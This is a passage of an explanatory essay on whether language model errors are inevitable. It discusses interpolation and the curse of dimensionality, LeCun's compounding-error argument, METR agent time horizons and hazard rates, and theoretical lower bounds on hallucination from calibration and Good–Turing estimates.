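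They then tested real images. Interpolation might be more common inside a neural network, which converts each image into a shorter list of numbers that makes the categories easier to separate. Balestriero and colleagues used a network called ResNet18, which represents an image by 512 numbers, and picked 10, 20 or 30 of these at random. The table gives the percentage of test images inside the hull of the training images for a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

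| | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95 | 52 | 14 |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 92 | 21 | 0 |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | 90 | 26 | 1 |

With all 512 numbers, practically every test image would be outside. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) similarly argues that when data vary in many independent directions, a model has to extrapolate even to new points from the same distribution as the training data, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape is near its boundary.

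Image classifiers perform very well on test images that are almost all outside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues therefore conclude that being outside it can't be a sign that a model will fail. This is nearly the opposite of the claim that models must guess, though the finding may look like support for it.

The clock photographs from the first section show how this is possible. If each position of the hand is represented by a point on a circle, and a learner has seen the sixty positions that mark whole minutes, the hull of those points is a polygon with sixty corners. Every new position is on the circle and so outside the polygon, yet it is never more than half a minute from one the learner has seen. Balestriero and colleagues confirmed with artificial data that a low intrinsic dimension doesn't bring new points inside the hull. The dimension that matters is that of the smallest flat space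 containing the data, which is two for the circle even though the hand can move in only one way.

The distance to the hull may be more informative. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) compares ordinary CIFAR-10 images with versions with randomly shuffled pixel values. Test images fall outside the training hull in both cases, but the ordinary ones are much closer to it, because groups of similar training images form a surface near them.

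These experiments used images. For text, the result can be trivial. A common encoding represents each token as a list of 50,000 numbers, one of which is 1 and the rest 0. Every text of a given length is then a corner of a high-dimensional cube, and no corner of a cube is a weighted average of the others. Every new text is therefore outside the convex hull of the training texts, even if it differs from one of them by a single synonym.

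### Structure that removes the exponential growth

Stone's rate applies to neural networks too. According to *Robust nonparametric regression based on deep ReLU neural networks* (2023), suitable networks achieve the best possible rate for smooth functions, but without further assumptions they are "not immune to the curse of dimensionality". The paper also notes that deep networks have an advantage over classical methods when the function is compositional, meaning that it is built from simpler functions.

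The simplest further assumption is that the effects of the variables add up. For example, the price of a house might be one function of its floor area, plus another of its age, plus another of its distance from the station. *Additive Regression and Other Nonparametric Models* (Stone, 1985) proved that a learner can then achieve the same rate with any fixed number of variables as with one. In the example with one derivative and 20 variables, the number of examples needed falls from 10^22 to about 1,000, times a constant that depends on the number of variables. Donoho explains that when only a few of the variables matter, statisticians can guard against choosing the wrong ones by using a penalty that grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

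Few questions about language have answers that are simple sums, but later theorems allow much richer structures. *How do noise tails impact on deep ReLU networks?* (2022) credits Bauer and Kohler, Schmidt-Hieber, and Kohler and Langer with showing that neural networks escape the curse if the function to be learned has an intrinsic dimension much smaller than its number of inputs. Intrinsic dimension here is a property of the function, not the data. If a function of 20 variables consists of steps that each combine two numbers, as in a long arithmetic expression, the relevant dimension can be two. With one derivative at each step, about 10,000 examples are then enough instead of 10^22, again ignoring constants. *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2025) covers compositional functions and functions on low-dimensional surfaces. It adds that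 deep networks can benefit from such structure without anyone first selecting variables or reducing the number of dimensions.

Depth matters because a network with several layers can copy the steps of the calculation. *A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* (2025) restates a theorem by Tomaso Poggio and colleagues about functions computed in steps that each use only a few inputs. To approximate such a function of *d* inputs to within ε, a network with one hidden layer can need on the order of (1/ε)^*d* parameters. A deep network that mirrors the function's structure needs only about *d*/ε². For 20 inputs and an accuracy of 0.1, the network with one hidden layer can need about 10^20 parameters, and the deep network needs about 2,000.

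The structure these theorems require is very common. Any function that a program can compute efficiently breaks down into steps that each take few inputs. The paper concludes that a deep network of moderate size can approximate any such function. *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (Huang, Rosasco and Fiorito, 2026) proves error bounds that avoid the curse for networks that learn compositional functions from examples.

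However, even if a network of moderate size exists, there may be no practical way to find it. Modern encryption relies on functions that are easy to compute with a secret key but look random to anyone without it. A small network can compute each of these functions, but if the encryption is secure, no practical training method can find that network from examples. Bounds on learning from examples usually assume that training finds the best-fitting network, which for some functions could take longer than the age of the universe. In such cases, the curse of dimensionality is a problem of computing time instead of data.

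It is also unclear how low the relevant dimension is for language. Researchers can estimate the number of independent directions in which a model's internal representations of text vary. A small number would show that the model has compressed its input, but the theorems require the correct answers to depend on the text in a simple way. For example, a question about a person's date of birth is short and grammatically simple, but that does not make the date easier to work out.

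### The same dimension with different error rates

A learner can also escape the curse by starting with the right set of candidate rules. Suppose it must answer "yes" or "no" for strings of 100 binary digits, of which there are about 10^30. The correct answer is "yes" if certain digits include an even number of ones, and "no" otherwise. The learner knows that the rule has this form, but not which digits count, so there are 2^100 candidate rules. Each random example eliminates any particular wrong rule with a probability of one half, so after 110 examples the chance that any wrong rule remains is less than one in a thousand. If none remains, the learner can answer correctly for all 10^30 strings after seeing at most 110 of them.

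Smoothness is the wrong assumption here because changing one relevant digit always reverses the answer. A learner that copied the answer of the most similar example would do no better than chance. Such rules are also very hard for neural networks to learn with the usual training methods, which improve a model by small adjustments. Even a model that has identified all but one of the relevant digits predicts the answer no better than chance, so training has no gradual improvement to follow. The right assumption has to be part of the training procedure used, not just one that some learner could make.

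The same calculation works for any finite list of candidate rules. Suppose that some program of a million bits answers every prompt correctly. There are 2^1,000,000 candidates, and any candidate with an error rate above 1% has less than a 99% chance of being right about each random example. About 70 million examples are then enough to make it 99% certain that every program still consistent with the data has an error rate of at most 1% on prompts from the same distribution. The number of examples needed doesn't depend on the length of the prompts, so long prompts don't create a shortage of data, although searching through the candidates would be hopeless.

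Now suppose a coin toss decided the answer to each 100-digit string. The dimension and the number of strings are unchanged, but a trillion examples would give a learner no information about the other strings. If it always answers, it will be wrong on about half of those it hasn't seen. With the digit-counting rule, the error rate could be zero after 110 examples. Dimension alone therefore doesn't determine the error rate, or even show that there is an error floor. The curse does prove that no learner can do well in every possible world, so a successful one must make assumptions that fit ours.

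Language models probably face both cases. Grammar and arithmetic have rules that carry over to new sentences and sums, while the birthdays of private individuals are much closer to coin tosses.

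## Whether errors compound with the length of a text

A long answer contains many statements, any of which can be wrong, so a model that seldom errs in a single sentence might almost always err somewhere in a long report. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who was also at Meta at the time, used this idea in a well-known argument that language models are "doomed".

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at Harvard, draws all possible token sequences as a tree. The correct answers form a smaller tree inside it. With every token it adds, the model has some probability *e* of leaving the smaller tree. If *e* is the same for every token, errors are independent, and the model can never get back, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

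(1 − *e*)^*n*.

With *e* = 0.001, the model leaves the tree once per thousand tokens on average. An answer of 1,000 tokens is then correct about 37% of the time, and one of 5,000 tokens about 0.7% of the time. Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the chance of a correct answer halves roughly every 700 tokens at this rate, and every 70 tokens with *e* = 0.01. LeCun calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)" on his slide, and wants to replace autoregressive models, which write one token after another.

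### One dimension per token

In a 2024 interview, Lex Fridman asked Yann LeCun whether generation might correct itself (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025, *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*). LeCun said no, calling it "basically a struggle against the curse of dimensionality" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

Each new token adds a dimension to the space of possible texts. LeCun's formula also gives the share of an *n*-dimensional cube that lies inside a central cube whose sides are 1 − *e* times as long. In Ellis's example, the inner cube's sides are 93% as long as the outer cube's, so in ten dimensions the share is 0.93^10, or about half.

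The analogy doesn't determine *e*, though, because a trained model doesn't choose tokens at random. Suppose that only ten of 50,000 tokens are acceptable at each step. Then only one in 5,000^*n* of the possible *n*-token texts is acceptable, a tiny share even for short answers. But if the model gives those ten tokens a combined probability of 99.9999% at every step, 99.9% of its 1,000-token answers are acceptable.

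LeCun thinks *e* will stay high because developers can train a model on perhaps 80% of what people ask, but not on the long tail of unusual prompts. He says a model will produce "complete nonsense" when a prompt is far from those it was trained on. A participant in the forum discussion *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed* objects that text can be unlike the training data and still be coherent and true. LeCun's own finding that image classifiers do well outside the convex hull of their training data partly supports this objection.

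### Independence and equal risk

In the same interview, excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, LeCun calls independence "a very strong assumption". His conclusion needs a little less than that. Let *e*ₜ be the probability that the model leaves the tree at token *t*, given that it has not left it before. If it can't return, then

*P*(correct) = (1 − *e*₁) × (1 − *e*₂) × … × (1 − *e*ₙ),

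however the errors depend on one another. The result falls exponentially if these risks stay at about the same level. It need not do so if they shrink as the text goes on. For example, if they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the product never falls below one half, even for an endless text.

Dependence between errors matters when the error rate in the formula is an average. A model might write 99% of its texts without any error and get 10% of the tokens wrong in the rest, perhaps because it misinterpreted the question. Its average error rate would be 0.1% per token, for which the formula predicts that 37% of 1,000-token texts are correct, when 99% actually are. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) makes the same general point, that (1 − *e*)^*n* is a tight bound only when errors are independent. It also cites evidence that error rates sometimes decrease partway through a text, and sorts tokens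 by how much they depend on distant parts of the text.

The risk of error also probably varies between tokens. After "The capital of", almost any model will write the name of a place, but it is more likely to make a mistake when it has to name the city. Suppose that a 1,000-token text contains 20 risky tokens, each with a 2% chance of error, and that the others are safe. The text has a 67% chance of being correct. Adding another 1,000 safe tokens leaves that chance unchanged, but applying the formula to all 2,000 tokens at the average error rate would give 45%. The exponent should therefore be the number of risky tokens rather than the total number of tokens.

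*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) applies this idea to experiments by Dziri and colleagues that LeCun cites on his slide. Accuracy at multiplication fell from 59% for three-digit numbers to 4% for four-digit numbers. The number of steps in schoolbook multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of digits, so a constant risk per step would lower accuracy only to about 39%. The formula overestimates accuracy here because something besides the number of steps made the longer problems harder.

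### Recovery

A model can correct itself in the middle of an argument, as people often do. Whether this counts as a return to the tree depends on what "correct" means. If a model writes that Australia's capital is Sydney and then corrects this to Canberra, its text contains a false statement but its final answer is right. Every sentence may matter in a printed biography, but only the conclusion matters in a chain of thought that the user never reads.

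Miranda proposes an alternative to LeCun's formula, in which a model that has gone off track has some chance of recovering at each step. If the model goes off track with probability 0.001 and recovers with probability 0.01, the chance that it is on track approaches 0.01/(0.01 + 0.001), or about 91%. The length of the text then hardly matters after the first few hundred tokens. Miranda suggests fitting both formulas to the success rates of models that work with a proof checker, but reports no results.

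Reasoning models provide indirect evidence against the simple formula. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted the output of programs far better with reasoning on than off, although reasoning meant writing many more tokens before the answer. If every token carried the same risk of an uncorrectable error, longer reasoning would have made its answers worse. The improvement doesn't show how often the model corrected itself, because the extra tokens also gave it more computing time.

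### Errors that lead to further errors

Language models train mostly on text written by people, which may rarely contain the kind of mistakes that a model has to continue from in its own output. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. For instance, a wrong date in the first paragraph of a biography can lead to a wrong age in the second.

In LeCun's formula such consequences make no difference, because a single error already makes the whole text wrong. They do affect how many errors the text contains and how likely the model is to recover. Errors too small to change the output can also build up. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, argue that this happens on tasks such as arithmetic, where a model processes similar tokens repeatedly. In their account, the model predicts a wrong token only when small errors in the attention mechanism accumulate past a threshold.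 They derive a formula for accuracy whose two parameters are a basic noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens. It agreed well with the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on a variety of tasks, with some deviations.

Accuracy can stay high for a while as a text gets longer and then drop suddenly. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) reports such an "accuracy cliff" on repetitive tasks, typically at lengths between 10 and 300, which are much too short for the context window to be the cause. If errors were independent, accuracy would fall by the same factor with each added item, but accuracy fell faster than that. The paper describes the data with a model from physics in which being right or wrong at one position affects every other position. The structure of attention inspired this model, but the paper doesn't derive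 it from attention.

### The length of tasks that agents complete

Long tasks offer a broader test than repetitive exercises. METR, a research organisation, gives AI agents software tasks and records how long skilled people take to do the same work. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it is predicted to succeed half the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning that its chance of failing is the same for each minute a person would need. If the hazard is *λ* per minute, the agent completes a task of *t* minutes with probability *e*^(−*λt*), where *e* is now the mathematical constant 2.718. This is LeCun's formula with minutes of human work in place of tokens. Setting the probability to one half gives

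50% horizon = ln 2 / *λ*.

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated the horizon at 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. If the hazard were constant, the risk of failure per minute would be about 0.2 for GPT-4 and 0.002 for Opus 4.5, a roughly 90-fold fall. The 95% intervals run from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes for GPT-4 and from 170 to 729 minutes for Opus 4.5, so the fall could range from 25-fold to 450-fold if the two horizons lie at opposite ends of their intervals.

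METR later found a mistake in its method that had tended to understate the horizons of weak models and overstate those of strong ones. In March, METR (2026) reported that the correction had cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut for Opus 4.5 would reduce the ratio to about 73, and any rise in GPT-4's value would reduce it further. By then, though, METR's estimate for the newer Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours.

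These figures don't measure *e* for a token, because agents can run programs and respond to error messages, and an agent that runs out of time has failed without necessarily hallucinating. But each task requires a long series of actions, and agents now complete much longer tasks than they did in 2023. They couldn't have improved this way if the risk of error at each step were fixed and irreducible, unless newer agents needed far fewer steps.

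### Does the hazard stay constant?

Ord's model also predicts that doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, and that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes and its 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He took the fit as a hint that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

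Hamilton (2026) tested the model by fitting a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change. The probability of success is exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*), where *s* sets the time scale and *k* sets the shape. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1 and declines as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. He found values of *k* below 1 for every language model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. The table shows the effect of *k* for agents or people with the same 50% horizon.

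| Length of task | *k* = 1 | *k* = 0.6 | *k* = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted Hamilton's result and dropped the assumption that the hazard rate is constant. He noted that *k* had hardly changed from older to newer models, and that the newer models improved because their hazard rate was lower throughout the task. Hamilton warns that the data are limited and that METR's curve fits them about as well.

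A declining hazard can also arise if tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose each task has a constant hazard, but some have a higher one than others. The agent fails most of the hard tasks early, so the ones it is still working on are mostly easy, and the overall hazard falls even though it stays constant for each task. Ord mentioned this possibility in 2025.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows that tasks differ in how likely a model is to fail them. METR normally runs each task six times. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes would imply six successes out of six on at most about 6% of these tasks. Its results depended mostly on the task, and much less on chance within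 a run.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's success curves can't show whether the hazard declines within a task, and uses repeated runs instead. If the hazard is constant, two successes in a row on a one-hour task should be as common as one success on a similar two-hour task. If the hazard falls during a task, two successes in a row should be rarer than that, and if it rises, more common.

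None of Zhao's main analyses of METR's data supports a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in the older data set, they point to a rising one. In the newer data set, this finding disappears when only tasks that people completed under timed conditions are included. Even a real rise could mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than human working time, rather than that errors compound. Zhao notes that the method's assumptions can't be checked with the data, and that AI assistants did much of the derivation. Settling the question requires experiments that run the same task at several lengths.

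LeCun's formula describes one possible pattern of errors, and the evidence includes both better and worse ones. Even where the formula holds, it implies no minimum error rate for texts of a given length unless *e* itself has a minimum above zero. To write 5,000 tokens correctly 99% of the time, a model would need an *e* of about two in a million. In posts copied into the Japanese notes *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always err"), LeCun grants that training can make *e* smaller but insists that it cannot eliminate the problem. If *e* stays above some positive number, long enough texts will almost always contain an error. How small *e* can become is an empirical question, and METR's results suggest that the risk per step has fallen greatly since 2023.

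## Facts that the training data cannot settle

If a model has never read a private individual's birthday, no pattern in other people's birthdays reveals the date, so the model has to guess or abstain. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) calculated a minimum rate at which calibrated models must state falsehoods about facts like this. Despite the title, they write that their result "should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable".

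### Arbitrary facts and calibration

Kalai and Vempala call a fact arbitrary if nobody could work it out from the rest of the training data. Their example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday at Salumeria. A "factoid" is any plausible statement of this kind, true or false. Systematic facts, by contrast, follow from rules that a model can learn, such as 572 < 120,523.

In their simplified setting, the training documents are random draws from a fixed distribution. Each document contains at most one factoid, and all the factoids in the training data are true. The model then writes texts without a prompt, and its hallucination rate is the probability that a text contains a false factoid.

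A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she predicts a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply this idea to language models by comparing how often a model generates a factoid with how often that factoid occurs in real text. The model is calibrated if the factoids it generates with any given probability, say one in a million each, occur in real text with that same probability on average. This differs from calibration in the usual sense, which compares a model's confidence in its answers with how often they are right.

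A calibrated model isn't necessarily a good one. A model that generates every factoid with equal probability is calibrated, and so is a forecaster who predicts the annual average every day. But a model that predicts text well should be calibrated, and language models learn to predict text in pretraining, the first and longest stage of their training. For example, a phone keyboard should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", even though it has no information about what the writer had for lunch. If the same model writes whole sentences by itself, it will produce false statements about what people ate.

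### The Good–Turing estimate

The missing mass is the probability that the next document from the same source contains a fact that isn't in the training data. Nobody can observe it directly, but statisticians can estimate it by dividing the number of facts that appear exactly once in the data by the number of examples. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953.

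This works because, when one example is removed at random, its fact is missing from the rest only if it appeared exactly once in the full data. The share of examples with such facts is therefore the chance that a randomly chosen example states a fact found in none of the others, and the next example will state a new fact with about the same probability.

Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

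hallucination rate ≥ *M* − miscalibration − 300*r* − 7/√*n*

Here *M* is the Good–Turing estimate and *n* is the number of training documents. Miscalibration lies between 0 and 1 and is 0 for a calibrated model. The ratio *r* is the number of true factoids divided by the number of false ones. It is tiny for lunches because far more of the possible factoids about what Alexa Wilkins ate are false than true.

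The proof has three main steps:

1. Real text contains unseen facts with a probability of about *M*.
2. A calibrated model generates unseen factoids at least about as often as real text contains them.
3. The model can't tell which unseen factoids are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all the unseen factoids it generates are false.

The last two steps rely on the regularity assumption that, after training, every unseen factoid is equally likely to be true and has the same expected frequency in real text. Kalai and Vempala also prove weaker bounds that allow limited differences between factoids. They show that *M* is about the highest lower bound anyone could prove, because some nearly calibrated models hallucinate at a rate no higher than *M*.

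### People who appear once

The bound holds separately for each kind of fact, so we can apply it to birthdays alone. Suppose the training data give the birthdays of 1,000 people. Of these, 200 people (20%) appear once and the other 800 appear five times each. That makes 200 + 4,000 = 4,200 statements, and

*M* = 200/4,200 ≈ 4.8%.

If we ignore the error terms, a calibrated model must give a false birthday in about 4.8% of its birthday statements. This is well below 20% because the formula uses *M*, the share of statements in the training data that are about people who appear only once, rather than the share of people who appear only once. If 200 of 1,000 people (20%) appear once and everyone else appears at least twice, there are at least 1,800 statements, so *M* can't be higher than 200/1,800, or about 11%.

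The number of people who appear once, here 200, indicates how many others are missing from the data altogether. The model won't necessarily get those 200 people's birthdays wrong, since it could memorize them all.

A larger data set may or may not reduce *M*. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, a constant fraction of entities, such as people, appear exactly once however large the data set is, but this doesn't imply a constant *M*. Suppose half of the people in the data appear exactly once, and the number of people grows with the square root of the number of statements. With 10,000 statements there are 100 people, and *M* is 50/10,000, or 0.5%. With a million statements there are 1,000 people, and *M* is 0.05%. This fits the result of Suzuki and colleagues that enough data from a fixed distribution can make the error rate as small as we like. In reality the distribution isn't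 fixed, since people are born and do new things every day.

The 99% version of the bound is useless for birthdays. There are only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so 300*r* is 300/364, or about 0.82. This makes the right-hand side negative for any *M* below 82%. A later version of the bound avoids this problem.

### Judging answers and generating them

The later version comes from the OpenAI paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). It includes prompts and abstentions, and its bound covers errors of any kind. Its central idea is that a model that can't tell valid answers from erroneous ones can't reliably generate valid answers.

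*Why Language Models Hallucinate* divides the plausible responses to each prompt into valid and erroneous ones, and counts "I don't know" as valid. It then sets up a test in which a classifier must judge whether individual responses are valid. Half of the responses come from the training distribution and are all valid, and the rest are errors picked at random.

Any language model can serve as the classifier. Look up the probability that the model gives to a response, and accept the response as valid if this probability is above 1/*E*, where *E* is the smallest number of erroneous responses to any prompt. Kalai and colleagues prove that

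generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − *V*/*E* − *δ*.

The terms have the following meanings:

- The generation error is the probability that the model's own response to a prompt is erroneous.
- The classification error is the probability that the classifier misjudges a response in the test.
- *V* is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt.
- *δ* measures miscalibration at the threshold. It is the difference between how often the model's own responses are above the threshold and how often responses from the training distribution are.

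The proof for a single prompt considers the responses above and below the threshold separately.

1. If an erroneous response is above the threshold, the classifier wrongly accepts it. The test contains this response with a probability of 1/(2*E*), but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/*E*. Such responses therefore add at least twice as much to the generation error as to the classification error.
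2. Let *b* be the probability that a response from the training distribution is at or below the threshold. These responses are valid but the classifier rejects them, which adds *b*/2 to the classification error.
3. The model generates responses at or below the threshold with a probability of at least *b* − *δ*. At most *V* of these responses are valid, and each has a probability of at most 1/*E*. The remaining probability, at least *b* − *V*/*E* − *δ*, belongs to errors.
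4. Adding the contributions from above and below the threshold gives the bound.

Suppose a model has to give a date for someone whose birthday it has never seen, and it gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. The threshold is 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It misclassifies only the valid responses, and its error is 1/2. No date has a probability above the threshold, so *δ* is 0. With only dates allowed, the correct date is the only valid response, so *V* is 1 and the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.73%.

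Kalai and colleagues then apply the bound to arbitrary facts. Each prompt has one correct answer, which is a random choice and unrelated to the answers to other prompts. The singleton rate *s* is the number of prompts that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number *N* of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

generation error ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*.

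For birthdays, 2/*E* is only about 0.5%. If the singleton rate is 20% and the model is calibrated, the minimum error is 7.7% with a million training examples and 18.0% with 100 million. The minimum rises because more data makes the estimate of the missing mass more precise. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that memorizes every answer it has seen and otherwise guesses or abstains, as often as the training distribution does. With 100 million examples, its error is at most 20.1%, so the lower bound is close to the best possible.

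They also explain why *δ* should be small after pretraining. Suppose a model gives probabilities above the threshold to its own responses more often than to real text. Then lowering all the probabilities above the threshold by the same small factor would improve its predictions. Pretraining adjusts the model until no small change improves its predictions, so it should remove this mismatch if the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment.

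### Poor models and hard problems

The general bound applies whether the classifier's mistakes come from missing data, a poor model or something else. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, shows how a poor model causes errors. It predicts each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind", but a trigram model predicts the next word from "out of" alone in both cases. If the two prompts are equally common and these are the only possible continuations, it will be wrong half the time, however much text it is trained on.

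In a more recent example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 every time. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled out the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1. The task is hard partly because models receive the word as a few tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as letters. Errors of this kind disappear with a better model, so they aren't structural.

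Computational hardness also causes errors. If a prompt asks a model to decrypt a securely encrypted message, no practical program without the key can distinguish the correct decryption from a wrong one. The classification error is then close to 1/2, and a calibrated model trained on text containing correct decryptions would be wrong nearly every time. A model that doesn't have to be calibrated can output "I don't know" instead.

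### Why true data are not enough

In *No Free Lunch*, Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2025) drop the calibration requirement and ask whether a learner given only a set of true statements can avoid hallucination.

In a simple version of the argument, a learner must choose between two finished models. One model writes only about rivers and the other only about lakes, while the training data contain only true statements about mountains. In one possible world, everything the first model writes is true and everything the second writes is false. In another, the reverse is true. The training data are the same in both worlds, so any method of choosing will pick the false model at least half the time in one of them.

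This example is rather artificial because the data have nothing to do with either model. Wu and colleagues therefore prove a stronger theorem, in which half of the data are about rivers and half about lakes. In the first world, everything the river model can write is true, but the only true statements about lakes are a scattered selection among infinitely many false ones. In the second world, lakes and rivers swap roles. If the scattered selection contains many more than 2*n*² statements, a sample of *n* statements probably contains no repeats, and a sample without repeats looks the same in both worlds. In at least one of the worlds, the learner will therefore, more than a third of the time, choose a model with a 100% hallucination rate, even though the other model has a rate of zero.

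The theorem shows that for some pairs of models, every learner fails, and Wu and colleagues say that the argument extends to many other pairs. The theorem doesn't show that learning must fail for every set of models, such as all the models that share a transformer's architecture. It also assumes that the learner has to choose from a fixed set of models. Without this restriction, a learner can avoid hallucination by repeating random statements from its training data, but it would never produce anything new.

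The other half of Wu and colleagues' paper is about learners that do say new things. They require a model to contain as much information as the source of its training data, and they prove that a learner can achieve this with few hallucinations if it knows enough about the form of the facts, namely a class of possible fact sets that includes the real one and has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of statements that could be true or false in every combination.

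For example, statements of the form "This bridge can carry *x* tonnes" have a VC dimension of 1. A bridge that can carry 18 tonnes can also carry 12, so the two statements can't be true and false in every combination. A learner that has seen the statement for 18 tonnes can safely make the same claim about any smaller weight, even one absent from its data. For birthdays, the VC dimension is the number of people, because one person's date doesn't restrict anyone else's. Wu and colleagues prove that, for the hardest classes, the amount of data needed grows with the VC dimension.

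Even this knowledge may not help a learner that has to choose from a fixed set of models. In one example with two possible fact sets and two models, every such learner must hallucinate.

The knowledge has to come from outside the training data. Wu and colleagues compare it to the human feedback that developers use after pretraining. Developers don't train chatbots on raw text alone, so the result is less pessimistic than "impossible from the data alone" might suggest. For the same reason, the theorem can't determine how often a chatbot trained with human feedback will hallucinate.

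Bowen Xu starts from a similar principle, the original "no free lunch" theorem. Without some assumption about future cases, no way of generalizing from past ones is better than any other. He separates two kinds of hallucination. In false memorization, a model contradicts something in its training data. Developers can in principle correct such errors, because the training data are finite and contain the right answers. In false generalization, the model gives a wrong answer about a case that isn't in its data, and he considers these errors inevitable in an open world. (If an answer was once true, like the name of a former capital, he calls it outdated knowledge rather than hallucination.)

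In the birthday example, a wrong date for someone in the training data is a false memory. Perfect memory would remove these errors, but it would not lower Kalai and Vempala's bound, which comes from people missing from the training data. Wrong dates for those people belong to the second kind, although the model has almost nothing to generalize from. Xu's objection to constant abstention applies to systematic facts such as 1 × 2, but not to the birthday of someone missing from the data.

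### What later training changes

After pretraining, developers train the base model further to follow instructions and avoid false claims. This post-training can break the assumption of calibration. Suppose the training text always gives a date when it mentions someone's birthday, while the model outputs "I don't know" for anyone absent from that text. For these people, the model's response is always above the threshold and the response in real text never is, so *δ* is 1. The lower bound falls below zero, and the model makes no errors about them.

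A model that abstains when asked for a stranger's birthday predicts text less well than one that guesses, but its users lose very little, because a guess would be right for only about one stranger in 365. Users lose more if the model also starts to abstain on questions it would have answered correctly.

Kalai and Vempala give GPT-4 as evidence that post-training reduces calibration. OpenAI reported in 2023 that before reinforcement learning, GPT-4's probabilities on a multiple-choice test closely matched how often its answers were right. Afterwards, they matched less closely. Kalai and Vempala point out that this is calibration in the usual sense, which differs from the kind in their theorem. GPT-4 is also an old model, and the result doesn't show that post-training must make confidence less accurate.

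Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their example of a system that never hallucinates resembles the earlier program with a table of capitals and a routine for sums. They argue that hallucinations persist after post-training largely because most tests reward guessing more than abstaining.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model can avoid hallucinating by not being calibrated. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it generates a statement absent from its training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, almost everything new that a model states is false, whether or not it is calibrated. If at most one unseen statement in a million is true, their bound implies that, with 99% probability, at least 99.99% of the model's new statements,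 weighted by how often it generates them, are false. Most of a model's guesses are wrong if it spreads them widely, and concentrating on a few does not help because those few are probably wrong too.

So miscalibration helps only if it makes the model produce fewer new statements. The example of the abstaining model is consistent with this if "I don't know" doesn't count as a new statement. Das and Srivastava also prove that more training data won't help a model that keeps producing new statements at the same rate. But they point out that the framework doesn't really capture truth. It defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training data could produce, so a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it produced a true statement that Wikipedia never mentions.

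The bounds also depend on which questions people ask. Kalai and colleagues assume that prompts in use follow the same distribution as prompts in training, and they expect even higher error rates if they don't. But the error rate could also be lower if users mostly ask about facts that appear many times in the data, such as Einstein's birthday. A model can then have a very low error rate in practice and still satisfy the bound on its training distribution.

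### Facts that follow rules or appear often

Systematic facts violate the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. A model that has learned to compare numbers can judge an inequality it has never seen, so the Good–Turing estimate sets no minimum for its errors on such statements. Many other facts are partly predictable. Kalai and Vempala mention people with regular eating habits, whose lunches a model could learn to predict.

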